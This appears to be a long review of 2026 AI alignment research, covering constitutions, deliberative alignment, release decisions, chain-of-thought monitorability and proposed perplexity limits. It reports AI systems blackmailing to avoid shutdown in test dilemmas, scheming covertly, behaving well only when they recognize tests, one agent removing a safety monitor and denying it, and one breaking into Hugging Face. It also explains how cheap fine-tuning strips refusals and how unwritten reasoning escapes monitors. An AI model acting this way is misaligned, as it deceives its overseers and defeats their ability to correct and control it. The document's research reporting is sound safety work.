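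People write the principles once, and the model applies them to as many cases as the developers can afford. Anyone can also read the principles and object to them, which is harder to do with thousands of raters' choices. But the AI judge can misapply a principle consistently, and reinforcement learning will amplify that bias just as it amplified the raters' mild preference for agreement. The judge also has to understand the work it evaluates, because a principle against deception is of little use if the judge cannot tell whether a report is deceptive.

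*Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 moves away from a simple list of rules and is meant to teach the model how to think.

### Reasoning about a written specification

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, trains a reasoning model to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before it answers. In Constitutional AI, the judge uses the principles, but the trained model never has to recall them.

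Developers first give a model the relevant part of the specification and ask it to respond to a request. If a locksmith asks how to open a safe, for example, the model might quote the rule on information with both good and bad uses, consider how it applies to the request, and give general advice. Another model, which also has the specification, discards poor examples. The developers then delete the specification from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so it has to recall the rules from memory. Finally, they use reinforcement learning with a judge that has the specification. The judge sees the model's answer but not its reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to tailor its reasoning to the judge.

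This should help with unfamiliar requests, since a model that has learned a rule can apply it to a case no example covered. But it depends on the model's reasoning actually determining its answer, and a model could learn to cite the rules and then do what it would have done anyway.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported using deliberative alignment to reduce scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They trained models on principles that forbid covert action and require the models to disclose conflicts. Covert actions became much rarer in tests but did not disappear. The drop is hard to interpret, mainly because the models may have recognized that they were being tested.

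In a hypothetical example, a model acts covertly in 20% of the tests it mistakes for real work and in 2% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 30% of the tests before training, its overall rate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% = 14.6%. If it recognizes 90% after training, the rate falls by about three-quarters, to 3.8%, although the model would behave as before in real work. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing only the cases in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test, but a model may suspect one without writing it down.

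### Teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best published evidence on which kinds of safety training carry over to new situations. Anthropic had found that models sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried to correct this in Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misconduct in three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

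The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas, had a model respond to them, and trained only on the responses that resisted the temptation. In a second version, they told the responding model to think about ethics and openness, then removed that instruction before training. The model behaved correctly in both versions but explained its values more fully in the second.

They also tried quite different data, in which a *user* faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice. The model responds thoughtfully and in line with Anthropic's constitution, without taking actions or using tools.

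| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test, and it led to better results on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations less like the test. Training on data that resembles a test can therefore make the test less informative without making the model much safer.

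The quality of the advice mattered greatly. To produce the advice, the researchers divided the constitution into sections, had Claude invent and refine a difficult problem for each, and generated a first response. Claude then reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the response. When the researchers skipped this review and rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no added training.

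This result is partly encouraging for superalignment because the model improved by learning from its own more careful judgement, without people having to label each case correctly. But people could still read the advice and see that it was good, and the model already understood what the constitution required. The experiment does not test cases where people cannot judge how a principle applies, such as what honesty requires in a proof that only the model understands.

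Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution through synthetic documents, which resemble ordinary pretraining text. Training on a large set that emphasized stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Documents taught facts about the constitution better than the same material rewritten as conversations. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had done more than memorize it. Yet the models answered differently when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about their own, so they had not fully adopted the character.

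The researchers also tested a mirror image of inoculation prompting, in which they placed an instruction to the model to stop at nothing to reach its goals before examples of excellent behaviour. Training on these examples with the instruction reduced misconduct more than training on them without it. This fits the earlier calculation, since good behaviour is stronger evidence of good character when the instructions encourage the opposite.

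These results all come from one company's models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. The researchers say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work, and they do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

### OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI writes down the conduct it wants in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. On 29 October 2026 it reorganized the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes them:

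- Faithfulness to human intent, the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- Harm minimization covers firm safety boundaries and the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.
- Honesty and transparency apply to what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain.
- Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
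- Care includes attention to everyone affected and work that people can rely on.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. To allow this judgement without letting the model overrule people, OpenAI uses a chain of command. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Most other rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

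The same approach applies when a user's immediate wish may conflict with what he would want on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example from the Spec in which a user wants to send an angry email. The model can mention that he might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of his later view as a decision he has already made. OpenAI therefore favors human intent in the dispute over what a system should be aligned with. The model should also support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down, and flag signs of its own misalignment.

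Under another rule, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. If models followed this rule reliably, it would matter much less whether they recognized a test. But a model could also recognize a test of this rule and follow the rule only during the test.

Mowshowitz considers the Spec solid but thinks many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The experiments with Claude partly support this criticism, because the most effective data there were hard cases with careful explanations. He also notes that the Spec still consists mainly of rules for action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character. He objects that OpenAI removed a section on loving humanity along with its guidance on style. Less than two months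 earlier, Pachocki had written that an aligned AI should act with "love for humanity". The deletion does not prove that OpenAI stopped training for it, but the Spec and the constitution do differ on how much character belongs in a specification.

A specification affects a model's behavior only if training makes the model follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and says it is exploring new training methods. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI disclosed a week before the update that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The denial broke a rule that is easy to interpret, so clearer wording would probably not have prevented it.

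### Is safety training easily undone?

Someone who can train a model further can often remove its refusals cheaply. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and it then complied with a wide range of harmful requests. Later work by Qi and others suggested that this was partly because safety training in the models they studied had mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer. A model might begin almost every answer to a dangerous request with a refusal, yet still be likely to continue helpfully if someone forced it to begin with "Sure, here is". Training on examples that recover after a bad start extends the effect further into the answer, but the abilities remain in the model, and a determined person can still draw them out.

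Kutasov and colleagues tested whether a developer's own later training erodes good conduct, which matters more for superalignment. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One received only general training, and the other three learned the constitution from documents. All four were then trained for harmlessness with reinforcement learning. The versions that had learned the constitution kept their advantage, and combining the documents with reinforcement learning worked better than using either alone.

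This is good evidence that the effect is not superficial, but the later training pushed in the same direction as the earlier training did. Pachocki warned about a harder case, in which a model under heavy optimization learns to rationalize. He believes this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

Anthropic's released models offer some evidence on this case, since they also go through extensive reinforcement learning for capability. Anthropic applied its new safety methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the tests of blackmail and similar behaviour. But the scenarios were public by then, so they could have been in later models' pretraining data. They could not have been in the data for the experimental models, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios. On present evidence, safety training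 can survive further training that is compatible with it, but it is uncertain how well it resists training that pushes strongly against it.

### Must safety training grow with the model?

Developers used to train a model for capability and then add a small amount of safety training at the end. Brown's *High-Compute Alignment & Control* presents Stephen McAleer's argument that this will stop working as reinforcement learning grows. A model may learn to distinguish the tasks used for alignment from everything else it does, and behave well only on the alignment tasks. McAleer concludes that alignment methods must use large amounts of compute throughout reinforcement learning, as capability training does.

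One of his proposals is to train a grader that is hard to fool:

1. Developers collect tasks for which they know whether an attempt was honest or a hack.
2. They train one model, the generator, to produce attempts that the grader misjudges.
3. They train the grader on its mistakes, and repeat both steps until the generator rarely succeeds.
4. They use the grader to reward, and later to monitor, the agent they want to align.

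More compute allows a longer search for the grader's weaknesses. Brown points out that the first step requires known answers, so developers have to hope that a grader trained on questions they can answer will also work on those they can't. Brown also thinks McAleer overstates the change, since larger training runs amplify old problems such as reward hacking but may not create a fundamentally different one.

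Two results from Anthropic support the first half of McAleer's argument. In one, RLHF fixed the hacking model's behaviour in conversation but not in programming. In the other, Kutasov and colleagues traced much of Claude 4's misconduct to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools and so did not prepare the model to act on its own.

The advice experiment is evidence against the second half of that claim. Its three million tokens, a tiny amount for a large language model, improved behaviour in situations unlike any in the data. The quality of the data and the explanations in it mattered more than the amount. The researchers also added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to their safety exercises. Behaviour in the dilemmas then improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

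Safety training probably has to become more varied as models take on more kinds of tasks. Kutasov and colleagues warn that older safety data may no longer be enough as companies add more kinds of reinforcement learning. More variety does not require safety compute to rise in proportion to total compute, but a proportional increase could be necessary if capability training teaches bad conduct. Developers would then have to outweigh the reward for that conduct, and three million tokens of advice might achieve very little. If developers can find the fault in the reward, correcting it would take less compute.

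### Does safety training cost capability?

When OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT in 2022, the model's scores fell on several public language benchmarks. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. The training still made an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters so much more useful that people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

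Pachocki cites RLHF as alignment work that also advanced AI in general, because it was key to the first AI assistants. This overlap is clearest for goal alignment, since a model that understands what people want is both better aligned and more useful. Values can conflict more directly with performance. An agent that asks before deleting files takes longer to finish some tasks, and one that refuses to help with a cyberattack is intentionally less useful to an attacker.

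Some of the apparent loss of capability from safety training comes from models no longer cheating. A model that stops exploiting faulty tests will score lower on them without having become less able. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how cheating was treated, which suggests that this effect can be large. Measurements can also make safety training look better than it is. Ren and colleagues warn that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. A developer could raise a model's ETHICS score by making it more knowledgeable, then report better safety with no loss of capability, even though the model's conduct had not changed.

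A fair test of whether safety training makes a model less intelligent would compare two copies of the same model, one with the training and one without, on tasks that neither can cheat on, and measure how each copy behaves separately. Companies rarely publish such comparisons for their largest models. There is little evidence that safety training must make a model substantially less intelligent, but the evidence doesn't settle how much speed or commercial value developers give up when the model has to act more carefully.

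### Should values enter before post-training?

Advocates of safety pretraining think developers start alignment too late. *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, an essay about a paper by Pratyush Maini, Sachin Goyal and colleagues, argues that a base model should learn aligned behaviour during pretraining. In this method, developers add many examples of aligned behaviour to the pretraining text and label good and bad conduct with special tags. The model learns to predict both and to tell them apart. When people use the model, the software makes it generate only the kind of text tagged as good. The bad examples stay in the training text because the model needs to be able to recognize bad conduct.

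The essay bases its case on a difference between imitation and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for exploiting its rater's mistakes, but pretraining, which works by imitation, gives it no such incentive. If 1% of the pretraining examples are bad, one would expect about 1% of the model's behaviour to be bad, at least in familiar situations. The essay reports that Maini and colleagues, and an earlier team led by Tomasz Korbak, found that safety training during pretraining beat fine-tuning by significant margins.

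Kutasov and colleagues independently support part of this view. They believe Claude 4 blackmailed people largely because it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about fictional AI in pretraining. In one scenario, it misbehaved more when the AI in the story was not named Claude. Training on fourteen million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI significantly reduced the misconduct. Their method is a compromise between the two positions because they trained a finished base model on the documents instead of repeating its pretraining.

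The essay goes too far in suggesting that inner alignment, the problem of getting a model to adopt the goal it was trained for, is now basically solved. A 1% failure rate would still mean about ten bad decisions in every thousand. The essay proposes combining several copies of a model, but the copies are likely to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote would not remove. It also accepts in a footnote that a model's behaviour can become unpredictable far from its training data, where reliability matters most for superalignment.

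A more practical objection is that developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining to make models capable, so values learned in pretraining have to survive the pressure that Pachocki warned about. Rewarding good behaviour during reinforcement learning has a different weakness, because its effect depends on which situations the training covers. This is a good reason to combine the two methods, as both OpenAI and Anthropic do. An informative experiment would put a safety-pretrained model and an ordinary one through the same long course of reinforcement learning, including some faulty rewards, and compare their behaviour afterwards.

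Pachocki considers generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. As models grow smarter, they work with higher-level concepts and in environments less like those they were trained in, increasingly among other AI systems. They need to keep human values in these settings, whether or not they believe anyone is watching. No satisfactory theory predicts when models will keep those values, and he doubts that researchers will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. For now, he writes, the ability to test alignment techniques is arguably even more important than the techniques themselves.

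## Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release

Before each release, developers have to decide whether training has made the model safe enough. Their evidence is always incomplete because no set of tests covers everything millions of people will ask a model to do. They also need a standard to judge the evidence against.

### Standards for "enough"

The simplest standard is a set of behavioural tests. Testers put the model in situations where it could lie, exceed its instructions or help with something dangerous, and the developer releases it if it misbehaves rarely enough. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.1% of the time in similar situations. But if people then give it ten million such tasks a day, a failure rate just below 0.1% would still mean almost 10,000 failures a day.

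A safety case requires more, because the developer has to explain why the model will not do serious harm and give evidence for each step. *Implementing and Evaluating a Basic Per-Action Monitor for Safer Evals* (Haskins, Saurous and colleagues, 2026) takes much the same approach to one small safeguard, a monitor that blocks individual actions by an AI agent. It sets out the claims that must hold for the monitor to work, the evidence for each claim, and the remaining gaps.

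A model might be safe because it is incapable of serious harm, because safeguards would stop it, or because it would not attempt any. Developers can rely less on the first reason as models become more capable, so safety cases for the strongest models have to depend on safeguards such as monitoring and on evidence that the model would not attempt harm. The debate-based sketch described earlier argues that a model would not attempt harm, but says that nobody could yet make a strong case of that kind.

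Under a capability limit, developers agree not to build any model beyond a certain level until they can understand and monitor AI systems better, so they don't have to judge whether a particular model is safe. This makes most sense if tests have become unreliable and nobody can make a convincing safety case. However, it also holds back models that would have been safe.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

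OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the expected improvement as major, especially in handling tasks without human help. On 28 September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

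Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved the model because it showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what people had originally asked without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The second fault is closely related to autonomy, the model's main selling point. A model that asks permission less often can finish more work unattended, so training for autonomy may reward behaviour that safety testers count as a failure.

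OpenAI applied the first of the standards above, and the model failed. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, because a model that deceives people in tests is clearly capable of deception, while a model may pass only because it was given the wrong tests. OpenAI's decision is also more credible than a pass would have been, because it went against the company's commercial interest.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A pass that follows a failure needs particular scrutiny. Suppose a set of tests has an 80% chance of catching a certain hidden fault each time it is run. If the developer tests three successive versions and its repairs leave the fault in place, there is a 49% chance that at least one version passes. This is a reason to use new tests after a repair, though it is not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra has such a fault.

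On 30 November Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also came in September, but the timing alone does not show that one led to the other.

A pause in training addresses risks that a release decision comes too late to prevent. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still in development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem. Apollo adds that a misaligned model might run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor, and that the risk also depends on the company's own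 procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument. Jain likewise said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. To meet that goal, a developer needs a safety case before it starts a training run, as well as before it releases the model.

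### Models that recognize alignment tests

Behavioural tests are useful only if models behave in them as they would elsewhere. In *Measuring alignment eval tells* (2026), Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor of METR had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often notice that an environment looks fake, or that a task is a honeypot, a situation built to tempt them into misbehaving.

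This is more worrying than if models suspected that everything was a test, because they would then have no reason to behave well only some of the time. A model that can pick out alignment tests can tell when people are likely to be grading its conduct. However, a model may recognize a test without behaving differently in it. The comparison also doesn't measure how well models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, because a capability test is not real work. Testers can make their environments more realistic, but honeypots may be harder to disguise because a chance to do serious harm is unusual in itself.

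A calculation shows how much evidence testers could lose when a misaligned model recognizes their tests. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and it then passes five independent tests. An aligned model would pass each test 99% of the time. A misaligned one would pass 99% of the tests it recognizes, because it behaves well in them, and 40% of the rest.

| Share of tests a misaligned model recognizes | Chance the model is misaligned after five passes |
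|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 7.6% |

The five passes are strong evidence of alignment in the first case but provide little evidence in the second. The anti-scheming study discussed earlier had this problem, since its models may have recognized that they were being tested.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast in public models and getting harder to measure. That weakens any safety case that relies on a model being unable to do something, because testers may no longer have tasks hard enough to show where its ability ends.

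### Lower loss and unwritten reasoning

Monitors can also read a model's chain of thought for signs of intended misconduct. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this safeguard promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. They advised developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

OpenAI has relied on it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI describe monitorability as a core pillar of the company's safety cases. By monitorability they mean how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. They studied two stand-ins for how monitorable a chain of thought is:

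- No-CoT capability is how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning.
- CoT controllability is how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains.

Higher no-CoT capability or controllability makes a model harder to monitor. The study found that lower pretraining loss and some changes to a model's architecture increase no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

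The link with loss makes sense because loss measures how well a base model predicts the next token without first writing out any reasoning. To predict the number that follows a calculation in a program, for example, the model has to do the calculation internally. overfeed.news reports a related remark by Pachocki that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. So when loss falls, it is partly because the model can work out more without writing anything down.

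The study acknowledges that both measures are imperfect. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, which a monitor could then read. But a safety case has to cover what the model could do, so the developer can no longer assume that difficult misconduct would require visible reasoning.

Findings on controllability have become less reassuring during 2026. In March OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly poor at controlling their chains of thought. In two families of open-weight models, larger models had slightly more control, but control fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. The November study shows that reinforcement learning can also increase control, so developers cannot count on post-training to keep it low. In April METR reported in *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (2026) that a small amount of extra training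 tripled average controllability in four models, from 2.9% to a still low 8.8%, on tasks unlike those in the training.

Developers may be able to push in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a stage of post-training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer:

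information = H(answer) − H(answer | reasoning)

H is uncertainty in bits. If a reader who sees only the request thinks the model is equally likely to help or refuse, H is 1 bit. If also reading the reasoning makes the reader 90% sure which the model will do, H falls to 0.47 bits, so the reasoning provided 0.53 bits of information.

Researchers tried this method on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. In models without such damage, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses. The method needs no labels and no monitor in the training loop, so it does not give the model a direct reason to satisfy a particular monitor. The results are an encouraging sign that readability depends partly on what developers train for. Researchers do not yet know whether the gains would last in a far better base model,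 which would need written reasoning for fewer tasks.

### Pachocki's common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes that companies limit development based on loss, even though improvements in loss seem to be undermining their monitors. He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compression, so loss could be a shared benchmark of general intelligence no matter how much of the development AI does.

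He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, which OpenAI could reach within months at its 2026 rate. He does not know what these abilities will be, and developers may not be testing for them. At the same time, he expects today's main methods of checking alignment to deteriorate further and models to become more aware of tests and training.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal in full. Pachocki wants developers to have agreed, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to attack their safety cases to find flaws. He also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a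 successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Further limits would follow.

Loss has two advantages for this purpose. If lower loss makes models better at unwritten reasoning, a limit on loss directly slows the decline of an important safeguard, while a limit on benchmark scores would do so only indirectly. Developers also measure loss on a base model's predictions of ordinary text, so the model has no staged dilemma to recognize. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many schemes for pacing AI development.

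### Would a limit on loss work?

A limit on loss per token would treat companies unequally. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its models' loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 760 on the same 4,000-character passage. If one company's tokenizer produces 1,000 tokens and the other's 1,300, their losses are 0.76 and 0.58 per token. A rule that stops models with a loss below 0.70 per token would stop only the second, although both predict the passage equally well.

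Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both models 0.19. OpenAI employees replied to the objection by saying that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that the adjustment is easy, but companies would also need a common test set, since each now uses its own code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, AI Futures Project, 2026) think a reasonable third party could make one fairly easily. The test set would have to stay secret, or developers could train on it.

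The gains from reinforcement learning are a more serious problem because no change of units would capture them. In an example from Kaplan, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35–75%. If the leading open-weight models gained 20 points a year, models at a fixed perplexity would gain about 10. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other pretraining data.

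If this estimate applies to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. The effect could be smaller, because companies would move researchers and computing power into post-training. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models, particularly under a limit. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that current base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably build smarter systems without breaking the limit.

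Companies could also manipulate the number. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite. In a less extreme version, a developer could move a tenth of every probability to a useless extra token, which would raise loss by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would rise from 0.761 to 0.866, close to GPT-4.5's. Software could discard the extra token whenever anyone used the model.

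An auditor with access to the model would catch either trick at once. The harder cases are changes a company might have made anyway, such as a new tokenizer, the learning-rate adjustments Kaplan mentioned, or a training objective that predicts several tokens at a time. Davidmanheim accepts that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks a base model's loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures. On that view, the objection is mainly a reason to have competent auditors, which any limit would need.

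Unused research would also accumulate while the limit was in force. If companies stopped at 0.70 for a year while their methods kept improving at OpenAI's 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, the first model after the limit ended could reach about 0.54. That step would be larger than the whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and nobody would have had intermediate models to study. This example is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that research would continue as fast without new frontier models. But if gw's account of OpenAI's recent progress is right, the company has already made a smaller jump of this kind by accident.

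Thieves could steal the unused methods, or a company could break the agreement and catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues answer that almost every way of slowing AI creates a similar backlog. Delaying deployment, for example, builds up unused capable models. A backlog does more harm than good only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and lifting the limit gradually would reduce the jump. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. This restriction would address the cause of the backlog, but inspectors would find it much harder to verify than a number measured on a finished base model.

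The milestone may be the least developed part of the plan. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, writes that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is. "A successor to CoT monitors" does not specify how much misconduct the new monitor must catch or under what conditions. A usable milestone might require the monitor to find a set share of the faults that independent researchers had planted in a model. The monitor might still miss other kinds of faults, but companies could agree in advance on what counts as success. Stein-Perlman would prefer caps on computing power or required delays before deployment.

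### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's data and shares his concern. He writes that, given the uncertainty about alignment, companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build more capable successors and people lose control of the process. A limit on loss alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

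Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and track three others alongside it:

- the model's overall capability after all its training;
- its ability to evade monitoring;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

These are more closely related to the dangers people fear than loss is, but they are harder to measure. Measurements of overall capability depend on how well testers elicit it, a test of monitoring may not work if the model recognizes that it is being tested, and METR could only give a wide range for its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic.

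Pachocki had already allowed for "other measurements", so the two proposals are compatible. One way to combine them is to stop at whichever limit a model reaches first. With limits of 0.89 on loss and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, GPT-4o would have passed. GPT-4.5 would have reached the loss limit, and o1 and o3 would have reached the capability limit. A company could not escape this rule just by moving its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

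Larsen and colleagues take a similar view of Pachocki's plan. They examined a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and judged it good but "less good than other pacing proposals". Because they want to slow AI progress now, they are not much concerned that nobody can say which level of loss is dangerous. They also think an incomplete standard could be amended and that egregious cheating would probably be discovered. Their main worry about an incomplete standard is that it could crowd out better measures, but they expect the benefit of having a real standard to outweigh this risk. They support the plan only if a reasonable third party adjudicates, and Pachocki's essay does not name one.

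Kaplan's post includes outside evaluators embedded in the companies, and recent practice shows how much the terms they work under matter. In October 2026 METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026 and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future, following an Anthropic announcement that described greater access for independent evaluators. Anyone judging whether companies stay within common limits would need to measure the base model directly and publish the result without the company's permission.

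## Automating alignment research

OpenAI's Superalignment team hoped in 2023 that AI would eventually do most alignment research. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments. The first substantial experiments in automating this research came in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that fine-tunes models, with little human help, to remove safety failures such as sycophancy. Two larger studies from Anthropic's Fellows programme followed in April and August. Both gave the agents a problem with a numerical score, which most alignment problems lack.

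### Tasks with a score and tasks of judgement

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts agree on whether someone has succeeded. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and experts may disagree about success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably recognize a bus in a picture, even though nobody can define exactly what makes a picture show one. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, which may include deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one.

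Alignment research has more tasks that depend on fuzzy judgement than capability research does. Developers cannot safely test whether a model would betray people by giving it the chance, so researchers measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests. Even when these tests give precise scores, researchers must judge whether they measure the right thing and what the results imply.

### Nine agents working on one number

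In the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose the problem of training a strong "student" model on labels from a weak "teacher" model. They scored results by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 1 when the student does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred.

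Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work in parallel. Each agent had its own workspace and access to a forum for sharing findings and a server that returned the PGR of submitted predictions. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, after 800 cumulative hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

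One of their methods, which scored 0.75, keeps only the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representations. If the strong model represents twenty examples similarly and the weak teacher gave nineteen of them the same label, the remaining label is probably wrong, and the method is likely to drop that example.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents that all started from the same instructions soon settled on similar ideas. They still reached almost three times the human score, but agents did much better when each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. They did worse with a fixed workflow, because it pushed them into full experiments before they had tested an idea in a small experiment.

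The comparison with people is uneven. The agents worked for 800 hours, while the two researchers worked for a total of 112 if they kept eight-hour days. The agents could also invent new methods, whereas the researchers tuned existing ones. The result is therefore better evidence of how much research $18,000 can now buy than of how an agent compares with a person over the same number of hours.

The methods only partly transferred to other data. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging solutions to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging code, which was still about double the human baseline. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's predictions before training, which were poor on code.

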